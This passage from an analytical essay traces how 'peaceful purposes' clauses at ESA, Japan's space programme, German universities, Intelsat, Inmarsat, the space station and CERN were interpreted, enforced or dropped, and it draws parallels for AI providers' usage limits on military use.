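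The peaceful-purposes clause in Article II also covers optional programmes, because the annex that governs them requires ESA to carry them out in accordance with the convention. But a government that thinks an optional programme breaches the convention can avoid paying for it by sending a letter, so it has little incentive to raise the objection with a dozen or more allies. If every member had to contribute, a government with doubts would have to defend the expense at home and might oppose the programme.

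The opt-out is also incomplete. Every member pays toward ESA's fixed common costs, so a country that declines to join the new programme still helps maintain the agency that runs it. Aschbacher also plans to draw on existing ESA missions for the programme.

Outsiders cannot challenge any of this, since only member states and the agency can demand arbitration. But one member government can start a case alone, and the tribunal's ruling binds both sides with no appeal. The clause would therefore have been enforceable in 2025 if a single member had been willing to bring a case.

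The convention has protected ESA's civilian research better through mandatory funding than through the word "peaceful". Members must contribute to the science budget, and they can change the amount only by unanimous vote. Exploration is just as peaceful, but contributions to it are optional, and its funding fell short in Bremen.

### The neutral members

Austria, Ireland and Switzerland had the most obvious reasons to defend the strict reading, because all three are neutral. They are now the only ESA members outside NATO. In 2002, five of the fifteen members were outside it, but Finland and Sweden have since joined the alliance, and most of the countries that have entered ESA since then were already in NATO. The group most likely to object has shrunk from a third of the membership to about an eighth.

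Any of the three neutral states could have vetoed an amendment to Article II, but none could have stopped the programme alone. The other members left the text unchanged and so avoided the only decision that a neutral state could veto. Neutral governments could still stay out of the programme. Aschbacher repeatedly assured members that joining was voluntary and that ESA did not intend to operate military satellites, which suited France as well as the neutral states. Governments could also put their position on record, and ESA (2025) notes that some participating states made specific statements about their subscriptions in Bremen. Neither the assurances nor the statements changed Article II or the ministers' resolution on defence.

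Neutrality may not imply a strict reading of "peaceful". In June 2025 the Austrian armed forces and the Dutch defence ministry agreed to pay €10 million for three small military satellites, according to the European Defence Agency's *EDA signs with ISISPACE for LEO2VLEO satellite constellation launch* (2025). Austria evidently sees no conflict between neutrality and owning military satellites. But it bought them through a defence agency, so the contract does not establish what Austria thinks ESA is for. Renato Krpoun of Switzerland chaired the council that passed the enabling resolution that month, but a chairman's job is to bring the members together, so his role reveals little about Switzerland's own view.

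### Law and consent

ESA's defenders have a good legal case. The Outer Space Treaty leaves Earth orbit open to reconnaissance satellites, and Madden says most international organisations support ESA's reading. If the words in ESA's clause mean what they mean elsewhere in space law, the clause easily allows a surveillance network for European governments.

Scholars disagree about that premise, according to the International Institute of Space Law's *Peaceful Purposes*. Members of an organisation can also promise each other more than general law requires, and the word "exclusively" suggests that ESA's founders did. ESA designs and builds satellites and has no troops or weapons, so a clause that barred it only from aggression would prohibit almost nothing it was ever likely to do.

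The better argument is that ESA's members consented. All the parties to ESA's treaty sit on its council, and international law accepts their shared practice as evidence of what the treaty means. If all 23 agree that defence is peaceful, as Aschbacher says they do, few lawyers would call the programme a breach. The members also had serious reasons for supporting it. Parsonson points out that the EU's own space agency has very little technical expertise and that the French and German agencies have only national mandates. Keeping ESA civilian might have meant building a second agency during a security crisis.

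All of that would also have justified an amendment. An amendment needs formal acceptance from every member government, which in many countries involves parliament, while the Bremen resolution needed only the agreement of the ministers present. Japan at least passed a law when it made a similar shift. If the members were as united as Aschbacher says, they could have written "non-aggressive" into Article II and let their parliaments vote on it. Because they reinterpreted the clause instead, they never tested whether all 23 would accept an amendment.

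## Does a strict definition last? Japan's space programme and German research

ESA's convention never defined "peaceful", so the agency could change the meaning of its clause without amending it. When Japan's parliament, the Diet, limited the country's space programme to "exclusively peaceful purposes" in 1969, the government did define the phrase, stating on the record that it meant non-military. It kept to that reading, at least in words, until 2008. In Germany, many universities and research centres have adopted "civil clauses", which limit their research to civilian or peaceful purposes. If precise wording protects a clause, the effect should be visible in these two countries.

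### A definition borrowed from nuclear power

The House of Representatives passed the resolution unanimously on 9 May 1969. Its text, which Suzuki reprints, is no more exact than ESA's convention, and the precise definition came from the debates around it. *A Guide to Japan's Space Policy Formulation* (Wakimoto 2019) reports that within a week of the vote, the government's view that "peaceful" meant non-military as well as non-aggressive was on record in a parliamentary committee.

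Legislators took the model from nuclear policy. Nuclear technology and rockets are both dual use, and the Science and Technology Agency ran both programmes. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Japan had allowed nuclear technology for civilian purposes only and had kept the armed forces out of its administration, funding and politics. For space, this meant that satellites could not serve military ends and that the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), Japan's armed forces, could not help to develop or run them. It is much easier to check who takes part in a programme than what the programme is for, and in practice the ban on SDF participation lasted longer than the ban on military use.

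In June 1969 the Diet also wrote "exclusively for peaceful purposes" into the law creating the National Space Development Agency. UNOOSA's *Selected Examples of National Laws Governing Space Activities* reproduces the law in translation, and the article that sets out the agency's purpose does not define the phrase either. So binding law contained only the vague words, and the strict reading depended on committee minutes and ministers' statements. The upper house added four principles for the programme, including openness.

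### The 1985 exception

In 1985 Japan's navy, the Maritime SDF, bought equipment to receive signals from FLEETSAT, a US Navy communications satellite. Maeda's *Transformation of Japanese Space Policy* treats this as the start of militarisation. That February, according to ISDP's *The Evolution of Japan's Space Strategy*, the government had told a Diet committee that "peaceful" still meant non-military and that the SDF could not own satellites for lethal or destructive purposes. But under what officials called the principle of generalisation, it now let the SDF use satellites of a kind already common in civilian life, or others with equivalent capabilities.

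FLEETSAT belonged to a navy, but it qualified under the wording about equivalent capabilities because civilians were already using similar communications satellites.

A test like this allows more as commercial technology improves. Once an American company began to sell sharp satellite photographs, the SDF could have equally sharp ones without any further decision by the Diet. The test also barred the SDF from having anything better than the public could buy.

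Aoki (2008) argues in *Challenges for Japan's Space Strategy* that a non-military rule was "doomed to be circumvented" because civilian and military functions overlap so much in space. Her argument is convincing for communications but less convincing for early-warning satellites, which detect missile launches and have little civilian use. The rule held Japan back from developing those satellites until the Diet changed the law.

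### Spy satellites with a civilian label

After North Korea fired a Taepodong missile over Japan in 1998, the Japanese government decided almost at once to build reconnaissance satellites. It named them "information-gathering satellites" and described them as multipurpose so that they would count as civilian under the 1969 resolution.

This label created a problem with the United States. In 1990, under threat of punitive American tariffs, Japan had agreed to let foreign companies bid for its civilian satellites, except those built for research and development. American companies then won 18 of 19 orders by Suzuki's count, or 12 of 13 by Aoki's. If Japan called its new spy satellites civilian, it would have to invite American bids for them, but calling them military would mean admitting that it was breaking the resolution.

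The government solved this by giving the satellites to the Cabinet Secretariat, a small office that deals with intelligence and crises, instead of the defence agency. It then called them "crisis management satellites" with both civilian and military purposes. They seem to have had little civilian use. Maeda reports that when an earthquake struck Niigata in 2004, the Cabinet Office used pictures from IKONOS, a commercial American satellite, instead of its own. It may have done so to keep its satellites' abilities secret, but such secrecy would itself limit their civilian use in a crisis.

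The rule still shaped what Japan built. The government limited the sharpness of the satellites' images to the commercial standard, and Aoki concluded that the satellites were "almost of no use for true defense purposes". Maeda puts the programme's total cost at about a trillion yen. Governments do not normally accept weaker spy satellites at that price to comply with a parliamentary resolution, so the rule clearly restrained Japan's government.

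### From a study group to a new law

Takeo Kawamura was science minister when a rocket carrying two of the satellites failed. The press and public blamed him, although he was responsible for the rocket and had no say over the satellites. After leaving office in September 2004, he set up an informal group of politicians from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, including vice ministers from the science, industry, defence and foreign ministries. The group met ten times and in October 2005 published a report of more than 100 pages, which proposed a minister for space and a debate on changing the resolution. Until then, Diet members had shown little interest in the subject, and many seemed unaware that there was an issue.

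Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, had a clearer motive. In June 2006 it called the resolution an obstacle to security, according to Tansa's *Diet resolution limiting space to peaceful uses an "obstacle for business"* (2025). North Korea tested more missiles the next month, and Suzuki says public opinion quickly shifted toward a looser reading.

Missile defence turned the pacifist rule in Japan's constitution into a legal argument for dropping the pacifist rule for space. As governments then read the constitution, Japan could shoot down a missile aimed at itself but not one aimed at the United States. To tell the two apart without relying on American data, it would need its own early-warning satellites.

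The ruling coalition introduced a bill in June 2007 and later revised it with the main opposition party. The Diet passed the new version on 21 May 2008, 13 days after it was submitted and after about two hours of deliberation in each house, according to *Basic Space Law stirs concern over expanded military use* (Namba, 2008). Critics often cite those four hours, which is slightly unfair because the first bill had been public for nearly a year. However, most of the real discussion had taken place inside the ruling party, and Namba thought most of the public did not know about the change.

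Article 2 of the *Basic Space Law* (2008), as translated in "The World and Japan" Database, is headed "Peaceful Use of Outer Space" and requires Japan to follow the Outer Space Treaty and "the pacifism of the Constitution". Articles 3 and 14 add national security to the aims of the space programme. The law does not mention the 1969 resolution, and Suzuki described the bill as changing only the interpretation of that resolution. The Diet therefore reinterpreted the resolution by statute and never formally withdrew it.

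Part of the old rule lasted a little longer, as a peaceful-purposes limit in the law governing JAXA, which had absorbed the National Space Development Agency in 2003. The Diet removed the limit in June 2012, in legislation that also ended the science ministry's control of JAXA, SpaceNews reported.

### Military space work since 2008

The defence ministry received its first space budget, of 15.8 billion yen, in fiscal 2009. In May 2020 it set up a 20-person Space Operations Squadron to watch for debris and suspicious satellites. In December 2022 the government announced plans to rename the air force the Air and Space Self-Defense Force and to build a satellite constellation that could find targets for long-range missiles.

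That differs greatly from the uses Suzuki expected in 2007, which included disaster monitoring, peacekeeping and missile defence. He had also counted on the constitution to set the outer limit, but in 2014 the cabinet reinterpreted it to let Japan help defend an ally in some circumstances. Aoki had called this impossible under the constitution as interpreted in 2008. The constitution is far harder to amend than an ordinary law, but the cabinet made this change without altering its text.

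### What the rule achieved and what it cost

For 39 years the strict reading prevented the SDF from owning satellites. The last ten of those years came after a North Korean missile had crossed the country, so the rule lasted a decade despite a serious threat. The findings of Kawamura's group suggest that this was partly due to inattention.

Maeda, a physicist, also credits the rule and its four supporting principles with a distinctive scientific programme. In 1998 Japan's non-military space budget was about 15 per cent of America's and half of Europe's, yet its space scientists played a leading role. This is plausible because a civilian agency had no military projects competing for its engineers. But the United States did excellent space science alongside a huge military programme, so the rule may have contributed little to Japan's success.

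Critics also complained that the rule hurt industry. Japanese manufacturers had lost the civilian market to American firms under the 1990 accord, and the resolution kept them from getting the military orders that might have replaced it. Suzuki also told SpaceNews that the programme had pursued technology for its own sake and produced expensive rockets and satellites of little practical use. He partly blamed the peaceful-purposes rule, but the science ministry's priorities seem a likelier cause, since the rule did not stop the ministry from building useful civilian satellites.

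Supporters of the old definition made their case mostly after the vote. Sunao Tsuboi, a leader of Japan's atomic-bomb survivors, told Namba that it is hard to separate self-defence from aggression, and harder still in space. He said the government should have kept to the 1969 resolution. Satoru Ikeuchi, an astrophysicist, predicted that "nonaggression" would turn into "empty rhetoric". He cited the SDF, which grew out of a police reserve and by then was serving abroad. The plan for targeting satellites gives his warning some weight, though the plan's supporters would call the missiles a deterrent.

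The Hiroshima Peace Media Center editorial *Limiting the military application of the Basic Space Law* (2008) conceded that the peaceful-purposes principle had held back effective space development. Instead of a return to the strict rule, it called for a public discussion of new limits and a firm line against weapons in space.

Openness also declined, although the campaign against the resolution had focused on defence and industry. Article 23 of the new law requires the state to "adequately control information" about space. The astronomer Sumio Ishizuki feared that this would restrict what researchers could publish. Maeda reports that the committee that drafted the first space plan under the law met entirely in private, and that the 1969 principle of openness disappeared along with the other three. The openness rule had been attached to the peace rule and had no separate legal basis.

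### Karlsruhe's clause and the merger

Germany's oldest well-known civil clause, like Japan's model, came from nuclear technology. The nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe had the clause from its foundation in 1956. By 2009 the centre worked in many fields. That year it merged with the city's university to form the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), and the two governments involved disagreed about the clause.

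Peter Frankenberg, science minister of the state of Baden-Württemberg, considered the clause unnecessary in a democracy with a democratic army. The federal government told parliament that it had always treated keeping the clause as a condition of the merger, but only for the work of the former research centre. It said the state should decide whether to extend the clause to the university. *Zivilklausel für das Karlsruher Institut für Technologie* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2009) contains the government's answers and also mentions an appeal by 60 public figures, including the mayor of Hiroshima, against allowing nuclear and weapons research in the same institution.

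The result was a single institution with different rules for its two halves. Under Land Baden-Württemberg's *Gesetz über das Karlsruher Institut für Technologie* (2009), KIT carries out its research-centre work "for peaceful purposes" and should make the results public, while its university work falls under the state's general higher-education law. Both provisions on the research centre were still in the version in force in April 2022. The state parliament could delete them by an ordinary vote, but that would put it in conflict with the federal government, which shares responsibility for that half of KIT. Federal involvement probably did more to save the peaceful-purposes clause in 2009 than the clause's wording did.

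KIT's president described current practice in July 2026 in *A conversation still in motion* (Hesthaven, 2026). A colleague had asked whether the institute would now build weapons, and he answered no. He added that much of its research, including work on drones, sensors and AI, has potential military uses, and that "we have simply not always spoken about it that way". Projects that need more protection than a university should provide go to partners such as the Fraunhofer institutes, an applied research network. One Fraunhofer institute in Karlsruhe belongs to the network's defence group. Hesthaven does not present this arrangement as a way around the clause, and there are good practical reasons for the arrangement. Still, a promise that covers one institution has limited effect when a partner in the same city can do the work.

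### Bavaria forbids the promise

Most German civil clauses are younger and weaker than Karlsruhe's. According to the magazine Ossietzky (2024), the University of Bremen adopted the first university clause in 1986, under the influence of the peace movement, and about 70 institutions had one by 2024. Universities usually adopt these clauses themselves. In 2022 only two states, Bremen and Thuringia, had one in their higher-education laws, according to a paper by an engineering academy, which the trade union ver.di quotes. One of the academy's two presidents was Johann-Dietrich Wörner, who had kept ESA out of military projects.

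Bavaria, by contrast, prohibits any restriction of research to civilian uses. The ban is part of a state law of July 2024, which also allows research results to be used for the military purposes of Germany and its NATO allies. No Bavarian university had a civil clause, so the ban was preventive. Wolfgang Fackler of the governing CSU told the state parliament that there was no freedom without security and that the law should serve as a model. Under the law, universities should also cooperate with the armed forces, and must do so whenever the state science ministry finds, at the military's request, that national security requires it.

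A teachers' union and many other plaintiffs challenged the law. In March 2026, Bavaria's constitutional court struck down the duty to cooperate on request, because only the federal parliament may legislate on defence, but left the softer instruction to cooperate in place (*Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026*).

The court dismissed the challenge to the ban on civil clauses as inadmissible, so the ban remains in force. Stemmler (2026), in *Zum Abschuss freigegeben*, reported this as permission for the ban, which is right in effect but simplifies the ruling. The judges reasoned in three steps:

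1. The ban applies to universities, and individual scientists remain free to refuse military work. It even widens their freedom, because a university can no longer rule out a line of research for them.
2. Universities have academic freedom of their own, which protects them against interference by the state. But a civil clause excludes certain research instead of protecting its independence, so academic freedom does not cover it.
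3. The ban does affect the right of universities to govern themselves. Only a university or faculty could bring that complaint, if anyone could, and none was among the plaintiffs.

The third step leaves a small chance of a successful challenge, since the court did not decide whether a university could win such a case. The second step is more debatable. The plaintiffs saw a civil clause as a way for an institution to take ethical responsibility for its work, which an individual's right to refuse does not replace. In 2009 the constitutional lawyer Erhard Denninger had concluded that civil clauses were compatible with academic freedom. That means a university may adopt one if no law forbids it, but it does not give the university a right to keep one against the legislature.

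Bavaria's government told the court that universities could still name non-military research as a priority, as long as they did not ban military research. Bavaria therefore allows a vague commitment but not a strict one. Precise wording can help protect a clause against reinterpretation, but here it made the clause easier to ban.

In July 2025 the Christian Democrats in Berlin's state parliament also called for an end to civil clauses, which they described as a brake on innovation, in CDU-Fraktion Berlin's *Verteidigungsforschung in der Mitte der Gesellschaft verankern* (2025). Baden-Württemberg's government was more cautious. Replying to questions in Birnstock's *Potenziale der Verteidigungsforschung in Baden-Württemberg II* (2025), it said that universities decide for themselves whether to work with the defence industry, and that it could not compare the amount of defence research between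 states because the projects are so often secret. That secrecy would also make it hard for an outsider to check whether a university was keeping its civil clause.

### What an ordinary majority can undo

Japan's legislature made the rule and later changed its meaning, while Bavaria's overrode a choice that belonged to other institutions. Both needed only an ordinary majority, and neither needed the consent of anyone the rule was meant to protect. The unanimous vote of 1969 gave Japan's resolution moral weight but did not make it harder to undo.

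A higher voting threshold might not have helped, because the three parties that sponsored the 2008 law, including the main opposition, together held well over two-thirds of the seats in both houses. A referendum, which Japan requires for constitutional amendments, would at least have forced a longer public debate. At Karlsruhe, the obstacle to change was a second government that wanted to keep the clause and had enough influence over the merger to insist.

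The strict definition did make a difference in Japan. Because the non-military reading was on record, ministers could not simply announce that "peaceful" had always allowed defence. They had to invent the principle of generalisation, accept worse satellites, and eventually ask the Diet for a law. The definition kept Japan's rule in place for perhaps ten more years after 1998 and made the change visible.

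## Can a clause control what users do with a shared system? Intelsat, Inmarsat and the space station

Japan's space agency and the German universities could at least find out what their own staff were working on, but an organisation that sells communications to thousands of users may have little idea what its system is carrying. The founders of Intelsat and Inmarsat had to decide what a promise about peace could mean for such an organisation. The partners in the International Space Station could each see what happened in their own laboratories, but they could not agree on which activities counted as peaceful.

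### Intelsat: a ban on some services only

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, ran the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964, and its permanent agreement took effect in 1973. Gantt, who compared the satellite organisations and the space station in 2003, notes that the agreement never used the phrase "peaceful purposes". Its preamble referred to the Outer Space Treaty and to the hope that the network would contribute to "world peace and understanding".

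The Intelsat agreement restricted military use only for a secondary line of business. Intelsat's main job was public telecommunications, which meant telephone calls, telex, fax, data and television, and circuits leased for any of these. It could also provide "specialized" services on request, which the text reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021) defines to include radio navigation, space research, weather services and surveys of the earth's resources. Article III, which JAXA publishes, allowed specialized services "other than for military purposes" but set no such limit on public telecommunications.

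Military traffic therefore travelled over the public service, which governments used just as banks and newspapers did. According to Gantt, the transmission technology made it practically impossible to tell government traffic from private traffic. Intelsat did not choose the callers either, and each member country's own law determined what its designated operator could send.

The drafters probably put the ban where Intelsat could apply it. A government had to request a navigation service, and would have had trouble hiding that it was for its navy. Enforcing a ban on military telephone calls would have required somebody to listen to them. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) notes that armed forces were building their own satellite networks, so the gap may also have seemed unimportant. But they did not rely on those networks alone. Robert Zoppa's thesis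 for the US Naval Postgraduate School examined the navy's use of Intelsat and Inmarsat alongside the Defense Department's own system.

### Inmarsat: a rule about war

Inmarsat's founders accepted a broader duty. The whole organisation had to "act exclusively for peaceful purposes", and member governments had to ensure that their national operators did not breach the convention. But the peaceful-purposes clause covered how "the Organization" should act, so a navy could argue that its calls were its own acts and that Inmarsat merely carried them.

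According to COMSAT's *Viewpoint*, the organisation's first service used the commercial capacity of three Marisat satellites, which belonged to a system created for both the US Navy and merchant shipping.

Inmarsat's lawyers did try to apply the clause to users. Their early rule limited ships in armed conflict to distress and humanitarian messages. It depended on what a ship was doing, regardless of who owned it. A destroyer on peacetime patrol could telephone home, but in battle it could not, even if its country was defending itself against an invasion. The rule was therefore looser than the non-military reading of the clause and stricter than the non-aggressive one.

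On the later exception for forces acting under the UN Security Council, Auckenthaler cites Wolf von Noorden's article in the Journal of Space Law, which treats use by armed forces as "A Question of Treaty Interpretation". Auckenthaler mentions no vote by the member states on the change, though he describes in detail the extraordinary meeting they insisted on before Inmarsat could set up its satellite-phone company. It seems that Inmarsat changed its own interpretation of the treaty and the members let the change stand.

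Inmarsat knew more about its users than Intelsat did. It had commissioned over 50,000 terminals by 1995, so it could presumably find out which ship carried which one. But it sold capacity to national operators, who resold it, and about 200 service providers and 3,000 dealers also stood between Inmarsat and its users. Identifying a ship also wouldn't show whether it was fighting at the time. Auckenthaler gives no example of a warship losing its connection.

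Governments could write a clear rule about warships when they wanted one. IMSO's *SES Agreement*, a separate agreement on using Inmarsat terminals in foreign ports, excludes "warships and other government ships operated for non-commercial purposes". The convention's peaceful-purposes sentence has no exclusion this specific.

### What survived privatisation

In 1995 Auckenthaler thought Inmarsat was unlikely to be fully privatised, because it provided public services such as distress calls. In 1999, under pressure from rival satellite-phone systems, its members transferred the business to an English company. The intergovernmental organisation, now called IMSO, remained as supervisor. Its treaty still required it to act peacefully, but it no longer operated any satellites.

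The governments did pass the duty on. Clause 2.3 of their contract with the company, which appears in IMSO's *French Text of the Public Services Agreement* (1999), required the company to carry on its business exclusively for peaceful purposes. IMSO would consent to the restructuring only if the company accepted this and four other public-service duties. But the contract gave IMSO very different powers to enforce the five:

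| The company's duty in 1999 | Could IMSO seek an injunction? | Could IMSO go to arbitration? | After the 2014 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain maritime distress and safety services | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Serve users of every nationality without discrimination | Yes | Yes | Deleted |
| Act exclusively for peaceful purposes | No | No | Deleted |
| Try to serve all areas that need mobile communications | No | Yes | Deleted |
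| Compete fairly | No | No | Deleted |

If IMSO thought the company was breaching the peaceful-purposes clause, it could demand a meeting with the managers, then one with the directors, and finally ask the board to call a shareholders' meeting. The drafters left the clause out of arbitration. Vagueness alone does not explain this, because an arbitrator could rule on a promise as vague as trying to serve remote areas. The drafters may not have wanted a private arbitrator to define "peaceful".

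IMSO had one indirect way to enforce the clause. The parent company had promised to make sure that its subsidiary kept all five duties, and IMSO could take the parent to arbitration over that promise. An arbitrator might have rejected such a claim as a way around the omission. IMSO does not appear to have brought such a claim or enforced the clause in any other way.

IMSO was also poorly placed to challenge the company. The company paid IMSO's running costs, initially £300,000 a year, and housed it in or near the company's own headquarters. IMSO had a right to information about all five duties, but the annual report it had to send to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, covered only distress and safety services.

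IMSO's strongest power was a veto over changes to parts of the companies' constitutions. Inmarsat's *Form 20-F* lists a single "special rights preference share" in the parent company at the end of 2008, which was very probably IMSO's. The 1999 contract required IMSO's written consent for some changes. But the only parts of the companies' stated purposes that the veto protected were the passages on distress and safety services.

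In September 2014 IMSO and Inmarsat agreed by letter to remove the peaceful-purposes duty. They replaced clause 2.3 with "not used" and backdated the change to 6 October 2008, so anyone who read the contract between those dates would have found a duty that the parties later treated as already gone. The likely reason for the change is that a peaceful-purposes duty on Inmarsat alone would have put it at a disadvantage against competitors. In 2008 IMSO's members had adopted treaty amendments that extended its oversight (IMSO 2024), and its rules now apply to every company that provides satellite distress services.

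Keeping the duty could have been expensive for Inmarsat. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2014* describes the company as a trusted partner of the US government and over 100 nations, with services for "national security, intelligence" and civilian needs. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2018* puts that year's revenue from government customers at $381 million, or 29 per cent of the total. Some of that came from civilian agencies, and none of it breached the clause, because the clause no longer applied.

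The distress duty fared much better. The current contract, IMSO's *Public Services Agreement* (2025), contains no promise about peaceful purposes, but it requires the company to report an unplanned outage within 24 hours, rehearse its recovery plans in IMSO's presence, and give five years' notice before leaving the distress system. If the company fails to correct a breach, the IMO can withdraw its recognition of the service. Outages are easier to detect than military use, and no customer benefits from them. Governments are among the customers who pay for military use, and they also make up IMSO's membership.

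Intelsat's privatisation in 2001 followed a similar pattern. The remaining intergovernmental body supervises the company's compliance with "Core Principles" (von der Dunk 2013, *Crossing a Rubycon*). These include global coverage and non-discriminatory access, but they do not cover military use. Both companies also need licences from national authorities. The Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorise and supervise private space activities, but this does not restore the lost clause because the treaty does not reserve Earth orbit for peaceful purposes.

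### The space station: each partner decides

The space station's partners discussed the meaning of "peaceful purposes" near the end of their negotiations in 1988. They could not agree on a definition, so they used ownership to determine who would decide. Each partner owns and controls the modules it supplies and, according to Gantt, judges whether a use of them is peaceful. NASA would apply American law to the American module.

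This allowed the project to go ahead without a common definition. Japan, which in 1988 still officially read "peaceful" as non-military, could keep military work out of its own laboratory while the United States applied a looser test in its own. Because the modules depend on a shared station, a partner that objected to an experiment in another partner's module would still be helping to keep the station running.

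The owner of a module can know exactly which experiments take place there, so the station does not have Intelsat's problem of unidentifiable traffic. The station's clause is weak because the partner whose conduct is in question also decides whether that conduct is allowed.

### Does silence amount to consent?

Gantt thinks all this practice supports the non-aggressive reading. He argues that Intelsat's drafters must have meant to allow military traffic on the public service, because they expressly excluded military purposes from specialised services. Governments then sent such traffic over the public service, which he takes as a sign that they considered non-aggressive military use compatible with peaceful purposes. He is more cautious about Inmarsat, saying that naval use "could suggest" the same reading.

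He is probably right that Intelsat's members accepted military calls. But that does not show they agreed on what "peaceful" meant, because the Intelsat agreement never made "peaceful purposes" a condition of using the network. His evidence also depends on calls that nobody could identify as military, which left governments with nothing specific to object to. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of consent.

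Inmarsat's own rule is harder to reconcile with Gantt's argument, and he does not mention it. Under a purely non-aggressive reading, a warship acting in lawful self-defence should have had full use of the system. The lawyers barred that use, and their later exception would not have covered it. Naval use in peacetime is consistent with the rule, so it cannot show that Inmarsat's members had adopted the American definition.

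Gantt himself reports that there was no consensus among the space station partners. Leaving each partner to decide suggests that they wanted to avoid the dispute, not that they all accepted one answer. Persoz's warning against reading agreement into silence applies especially here, because objecting to a partner's use of its own module could have reopened an argument that everyone had just agreed to set aside.

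### Providers that can see requests and providers that cannot

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers is better placed to control how it is used than either satellite operator. Its software can read users' requests, so the company can screen them, refuse some, and close accounts. Suppose the company promises that its model will not help select military targets, and then answers obvious requests for target lists. It cannot claim that it had no way to tell those requests from others. If it knows about them and keeps answering, outsiders can reasonably treat its conduct as evidence of what it thinks the promise means.

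A company cannot always tell a request's purpose from reading it, though. An army and a relief agency might use the same words to ask for the fastest route for forty trucks. Inmarsat's old rule suggests checking who the customer is and what it is currently doing, as well as what the message contains. This is much easier with a direct customer than with one who buys through a reseller. A company that has promised business customers not to inspect or keep their data has also given up some of the information it would need to enforce its limits.

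The company must also settle who decides which uses are allowed. If the customer decides, the provider may see every request and still have no agreed basis for refusing one, much like a partner on the space station. If the provider decides alone, the limit lasts only as long as the provider's management wants it. A contract could send disputes to an arbitrator and require an outside party's consent before anyone deletes the limit, neither of which Inmarsat's peaceful-purposes clause did.

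A provider that releases its model weights, or installs the model on a customer's closed network, is closer to Intelsat's position. It has to impose most of its limits before delivery, as Intelsat did when governments requested specialised services. It can choose its customers, withhold some capabilities, or require customers to keep records that an independent auditor may inspect. Once the weights are public, the provider largely loses these options, because anyone with a copy can run the model without being its customer.

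## Did the clause or the subject keep CERN civilian and open?

In 1953, CERN's founders promised to publish the laboratory's results and to stay out of military work. By publishing, they gave up control over who uses their work, as a company does when it releases its model weights. CERN has a good record on both promises, so supporters of founding charters often cite it, including when they propose a "CERN for AI". But the ban on military work may have been easy to keep because armies never wanted much from particle physics.

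### A field near the bomb but free of its secrecy

Around 1950 European physicists wanted large particle accelerators, but no European government was willing to pay for one alone. Politicians wanted joint projects that would be visible achievements of European unity. The atomic bomb had made nuclear physics important enough to interest both groups, but it had also made governments secretive. Lew Kowarski, a physicist who had led one of CERN's planning groups, wrote in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961) that atomic energy attracted public money but "invited security-mindedness and separatism".

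The founders' solution was high-energy physics, which studies what happens when fast particles collide. It avoided the taboos around uranium fission but was close enough to fission for successes at CERN to have "a beneficial influence on the national pursuits", by which Kowarski presumably meant governments' own atomic programmes. Britain had tested its first atomic bomb nine months before the Convention was ready to sign. A government could therefore give up military work at CERN and still expect CERN's physics to help its atomic scientists at home.

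To persuade governments to join the provisional organisation that planned CERN, its backers offered member states free access to all plans, estimates and drawings. A laboratory that published its results and did no military work was probably also easier to defend against critics, especially in neutral Switzerland. According to Hof, Ienna and Turchetti in *The Protest that Never Was*, an anonymous pamphlet in 1953 portrayed the laboratory as an American scheme to take over European science, and Geneva's communist party fought the laboratory in a referendum and lost.

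Delegates of nine countries signed the Convention on 1 July 1953, according to CERN's timeline, and the other three founding members said they would follow. Article II requires CERN's work to be civilian and open, and it limits that work to a list of activities: laboratories for research on high-energy particles and cosmic rays, and international cooperation in nuclear research. A defence programme would have to fit that list as well as avoid the ban on military work. ESA's much broader remit left room for one.

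Any single member state can veto an amendment to Article II, as at ESA. The Convention also bars the director-general from accepting gifts with conditions that conflict with CERN's purposes, so a defence ministry could not donate a machine on the condition that it be used for military work.

### What CERN can publish and still control

John Ellis, a theoretical physicist who knows CERN well, describes its current practice in a chapter of *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025). CERN requires all its research to be published open access, so anyone can read it free of charge. It has extended this openness to its software, hardware and infrastructure. The large collider experiments also release their data, usually some years after collecting it, so that their own teams can publish first.

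The publication duty makes the ban on military work harder to apply to users. In 1993 CERN put the software of the World Wide Web in the public domain, and armies have used the web ever since. CERN's *Technology Scouting and Promotion to Contract* concedes that "a mere publication of a technology cannot prohibit such use, but a contract can". The laboratory therefore releases different things on different terms:

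| What CERN releases | Terms | Can CERN rule out military use? |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Free for anyone to read | No |
| Open-source software | Free to use, change and share | No |
| Designs under its Open Hardware Licence | Free to study, change and share | No |
| Technology licensed by contract | Negotiated with each partner | Yes, and its contracts do |

Under the usual definitions, an open-source licence may not exclude any field of use. CERN wrote its hardware licence on the same principles, so anyone, including a missile manufacturer, may build from designs released under it.

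The contracts depart from CERN's early practice. On the cover pages of Kowarski's 1961 report, CERN claimed no property rights in any inventions the report described and offered them free to research institutions and manufacturers. CERN now owns intellectual property partly so that it can attach conditions to its use. This does not necessarily breach the publication duty, which covers the results of "experimental and theoretical work" but arguably not every magnet or chip that CERN's engineers design. The condition applies to what a licensee does with the technology, so it does not by itself exclude a defence company that wants the technology for a hospital scanner.

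Some of CERN's recent projects are close to fields of military interest. For 2025, CERN reported work on AI that processes data aboard satellites and on facilities for testing whether electronics can survive radiation in space. Reconnaissance satellites need both. Neither project is military, but such work will test the contracts more than pure particle physics does.

### Lasers, missiles and fences

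CERN also considers military work when choosing partners. Ellis once accompanied a director-general on a visit to a possible partner, but the talks ended early because the hosts revealed that they worked on military lasers. Another institute approached CERN about collaborating, and CERN dropped the idea after learning that it worked on ballistic missiles. Ellis names neither institute, so readers cannot check the stories, but they suggest that the clause has led CERN to turn away some partners.

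The rule has an exception for institutes that keep their military and civilian researchers apart. CERN works with some of these if a fence divides the campus and only people on the civilian side take part. Non-member countries also promise in their cooperation agreements to use the results only for non-military purposes. Ellis admits it is hard to check whether all of the roughly 12,000 visiting researchers respect this.

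In the early 1970s, the Nobel Prize-winning particle physicist Murray Gell-Mann was a guest professor at CERN when the Pentagon Papers revealed that he had advised the US Defense Department. He had helped plan a barrier against infiltration along the Ho Chi Minh trail in Vietnam. CERN's managers postponed his lectures to avoid protests, and he eventually gave his talk in January 1973. The clause did not cover his advice to the Pentagon because it was not CERN's work.

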